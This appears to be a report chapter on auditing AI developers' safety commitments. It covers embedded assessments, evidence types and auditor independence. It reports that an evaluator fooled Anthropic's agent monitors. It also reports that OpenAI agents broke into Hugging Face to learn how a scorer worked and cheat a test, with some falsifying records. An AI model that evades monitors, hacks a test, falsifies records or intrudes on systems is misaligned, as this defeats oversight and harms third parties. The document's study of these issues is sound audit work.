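Before a review begins, someone has to decide what counts as keeping each commitment. The easiest method is to grade every commitment as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. Readers can easily match these grades to the framework. But if a clause is vague, two reviewers may grade the same facts differently, as the coders of the White House commitments often did.

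Finance and technology companies more often use controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures that change a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, writes an objective that must be met to fulfil the commitment and lists the controls that support it. The reviewer tests a random sample of these controls. In a hypothetical example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough to use, stays accurate after release. The five controls include appointing two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control yes or no.

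A reviewer could answer yes for all five controls even though the safety case was wrong because the two monitors had overlooked a new kind of attack. A checklist can hide this gap between means and ends, which Bromley and Powell described. A company that writes its own controls can also choose easy ones. A reviewer should therefore report whether the controls capture what the company promised in the clause, as well as whether they are in place.

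Random selection can miss breaches too. Suppose a developer promises to retest its filters after every change, makes 50 changes in a year and skips the retest after five of them. A reviewer who checks ten changes at random has a 31% chance of finding no breach. Checking 25 would reduce that chance to about 2.5%, but would take much more time.

A third method grades how mature a company's processes are, usually on five levels. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when models will reach a dangerous threshold. At the lowest level, it makes few forecasts or none. At the middle level, which is a common target, it makes them consistently and managers use them in decisions. This method suits promises to improve at something, but it can draw attention away from a single urgent repair that would matter more than an orderly process.

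### One promise, four kinds of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence describes how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural evidence describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational evidence comes from watching and questioning the people who do the work, and technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them. The table applies all four to Meta's promise to release a high-risk model only with sufficient, validated mitigations.

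| Evidence | What a reviewer could examine | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers | Who must approve a high-risk release | Whether that person looks at the tests |
| Procedural | Release instructions, internal test reports, approval emails | Whether approval came before release | Whether the tests covered the version that Meta released |
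| Operational | Interviews, meetings, a step-by-step reconstruction of a past release | Whether testers had enough time and could delay the release | Whether the filters work |
| Technical | System logs, the filters themselves, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the released model ran with the validated filters | Why managers approved the release |

Each kind of evidence can change the reviewer's verdict. Suppose the minutes name a manager who must approve the release, and her approval email is dated two days before it. Judged on this structural and procedural evidence, Meta has complied. A tester then tells the reviewer in an interview that the team validated an earlier version, because the final one arrived the night before launch. The reviewer confirms from the logs that the released model used different filter settings. Meta has now probably broken its promise, and the reviewer would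 have to attack both versions to learn whether the change made the model more dangerous.

Technical and operational evidence is also the most sensitive and takes the most resources to provide. In the least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence and the company announces that a review took place. Such a review would add little to what outsiders can learn from public documents, and readers might easily assume from the announcement that it found no problems.

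### Three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues identify a March 2026 exercise at Anthropic as the first such assessment at an AI developer. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR employee David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

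Rein found that some agent activity escaped monitoring and that he could reliably fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within a day. None of his discoveries severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it was much less likely to catch any single attack.

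Rein's reassurance depended heavily on how little the agents knew about Anthropic's controls. He gave models 32 ideas for getting around the controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A human specialist scored about 90% on twelve of the ideas. Rein suspected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of the monitoring could get away with critical attacks. His conclusions therefore applied to the models of early March, and someone would have to repeat the test for more capable ones.

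This assessment examined a safeguard, so it was closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review. It could help show whether Anthropic's monitoring reduced risk, but it did not try to check Anthropic's conduct against each clause of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. The public got a short summary in March and fuller findings in May, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That study combined Rein's results with tests of several developers' models and information the developers had supplied. Charnock and colleagues note that the developers could not veto its publication, but that METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

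### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. The reviewers examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared on an unauthorised message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

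They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on a test. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that someone had broken in, but explaining why the agents did it required records that only OpenAI had.

METR reports that the evaluators could not question the model mainly involved, and that they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its infrastructure themselves. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it provided a much broader set only for the third visit. Even then, the evaluators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of the entries,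 apparently as small experiments.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the evaluators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR could not rule out that it had lied. Because the evaluators relied on a tool that was not independent of OpenAI, a later review would be more convincing if it repeated part of the analysis with another company's model.

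The agreed scope covered seven questions about the agents and the test they were taking. The parties excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records it reviewed came from 7 July or later. Under either account, the scope excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

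Because of these exclusions, the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had complied with its Preparedness Framework. It also did not verify OpenAI's account of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, and that the company hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

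### From short visits to permanent access

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments should become continuous, because developers constantly change their models, their monitoring and what their agents are allowed to do. They point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. Under their proposal, evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk work. If evaluators asked for more access, the company would have to grant it or give a specific reason for refusing.

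At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the developer monitors and restricts its internal agents, and whether its models stay aligned with its intentions throughout training and use. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would say publicly which recommendations it would adopt and by when. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. Later, evaluators could take the worst cases to a government body.

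Evaluators based permanently at a company may become reluctant to criticise the staff they work alongside. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. Rotation would be hard to arrange at first because few people are qualified, and each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

By September 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, two chief executives had committed to giving evaluators access inside their companies. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

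A researcher can treat these voluntary promises like any others. Amodei's version is fairly easy to check, because Anthropic could publish the date evaluators started, how many there were and which requests it refused. "Employee-like access" needs a more exact definition, since employees in sales and security see very different systems. A study should also date the change in conduct from the day evaluators could log in, not the day of the announcement.

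### How much confidence does an audit give?

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a result deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the whole organisation.

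Level 1 corresponds to best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. They suggest level 2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. Level 2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could establish that the company had not deceived them about anything important.

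That last condition shows how much current audits still rely on trust. A developer that kept two sets of records, as the Soviet whaling industry did, might pass a review at level 1. But a high level would not mean that a company was safe, because auditors could also be very confident that it had broken its promises.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would assess both compliance and adequacy. This is useful for a board that wants a full picture, but the auditors should report the two verdicts separately. They would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion once those assumptions no longer held. For instance, Rein's conclusions about Anthropic's monitoring would lapse when Anthropic's agents learned much more about how the monitoring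 worked.

### Who chooses, pays and edits?

The investigation at OpenAI was unusually open about its terms, which makes it possible to compare them with what researchers recommend.

| Question | At OpenAI in 2026 | What researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor (Brundage and colleagues) |
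| Who pays? | OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 | No significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the findings (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Who sets the scope? | The parties agreed seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request | Access to all relevant information unless the developer gives a specific reason (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Who may redact? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond a general account of the scope and terms | The developer may remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely look bad (Charnock and colleagues) |

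METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can at least learn when something important is missing. Amodei proposed narrower redaction rights for Anthropic, covering security, legal privilege, the confidential information of others and commercially sensitive material. Commercial sensitivity could still cover a lot. For example, a company might argue that customers would leave if they learned how weak its monitoring was. Evaluators therefore need the final say on whether a redaction hides a finding.

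Refusing a fee does not make a reviewer fully independent either. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with developers. While drafting the report on OpenAI, its staff knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Most reviewers who need to be invited back probably feel the same pressure, though few admit it.

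A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, shows how much such pressure can matter. Certain factories there had to commission regular pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

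Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied). This modest reduction came from changing the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same.

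The trial is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons between voluntary programmes because factories were randomly assigned to the new rules. It can't show which change had the largest effect, since Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together. The factories also faced a regulator that could order them to close, whereas a developer that fails a voluntary review may face nothing worse than bad publicity. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but would find it much harder to repeat an interview or a judgement about an AI model's motives.

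Parts of the design would still transfer to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned evaluators to them, and a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the assignment would not be very random, but it would at least prevent a developer from dropping an evaluator that had criticised it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a body that has government-approved standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

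### Security, secrets and staff time

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving reviewers access. A reviewer may learn how a company protects its model weights, and a thief could then steal that information from the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. This count shows that the danger exists, but estimating its size would also require knowing how many outsiders had access and caused no incident.

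The usual safeguards are background checks, company-owned laptops, logs of what evaluators open and limits on what they can take away. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which may require a company to send access credentials over the internet. Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators can't hand back what they have learned. A ban on joining a competitor for a year or so after the assessment would help, and an evaluator under such a ban could pose less of a risk than an employee who is free to move to a rival.

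Some of these protections can weaken the review. If the developer owns the laptop, logs every file and screens the evaluator's notes, it can see which problem the evaluator is pursuing. Employees may also speak less freely when a company lawyer sits in on the interview. Homewood and colleagues note that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation or would profit from a model's release. They suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear protection for whistleblowers.

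Legal risk may be the hardest objection to answer. A report showing that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue the company for negligence. While reviews remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would be worthless. Some proposals would let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade more companies to take part, but the published findings would then be more favorable than the full set.

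Staff time is a smaller obstacle for large developers. They already issue laptops and permissions to new employees every week, and a single contact person could arrange most of what evaluators need. The shortage is likely to be worse at evaluation organisations, which would have to take people away from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues also note that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the Hugging Face incident. If a review prevented even one such incident, it could easily save more time than it took.

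### What an inside view cannot settle

Inside access is most useful for establishing compliance and describing conduct. Reviewers can learn from logs when a test took place and from interviews whether anyone took its results seriously. They may also find internal records of how the company understood a vague clause at the time, which they can then use to judge whether it complied.

Working inside a company can also give evaluators the kind of evidence that process tracing needs. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI on 7 August might have heard any argument over restricting GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who arrive months later have to rely on messages that people chose to write and memories that may have changed. But even a well-placed evaluator still has to infer what the company would have done without its framework.

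The evaluator's presence complicates that inference. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. If compliance rose after embedded evaluators arrived at Anthropic, the evaluators might have caused the rise, and the framework might have had little effect before they arrived. A company could help separate the effect of the review from that of the framework by letting evaluators examine its agent monitoring from January and its security permissions only from July. If only monitoring improved in the first half of the year, the review would be the more likely cause. This comparison would mislead if staff tightened the permissions early because they knew the evaluators were coming.

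When assessing risk, evaluators can show that a safeguard fails, as Rein did, and test whether a repair works. They cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe, and they see little of what other developers are doing.
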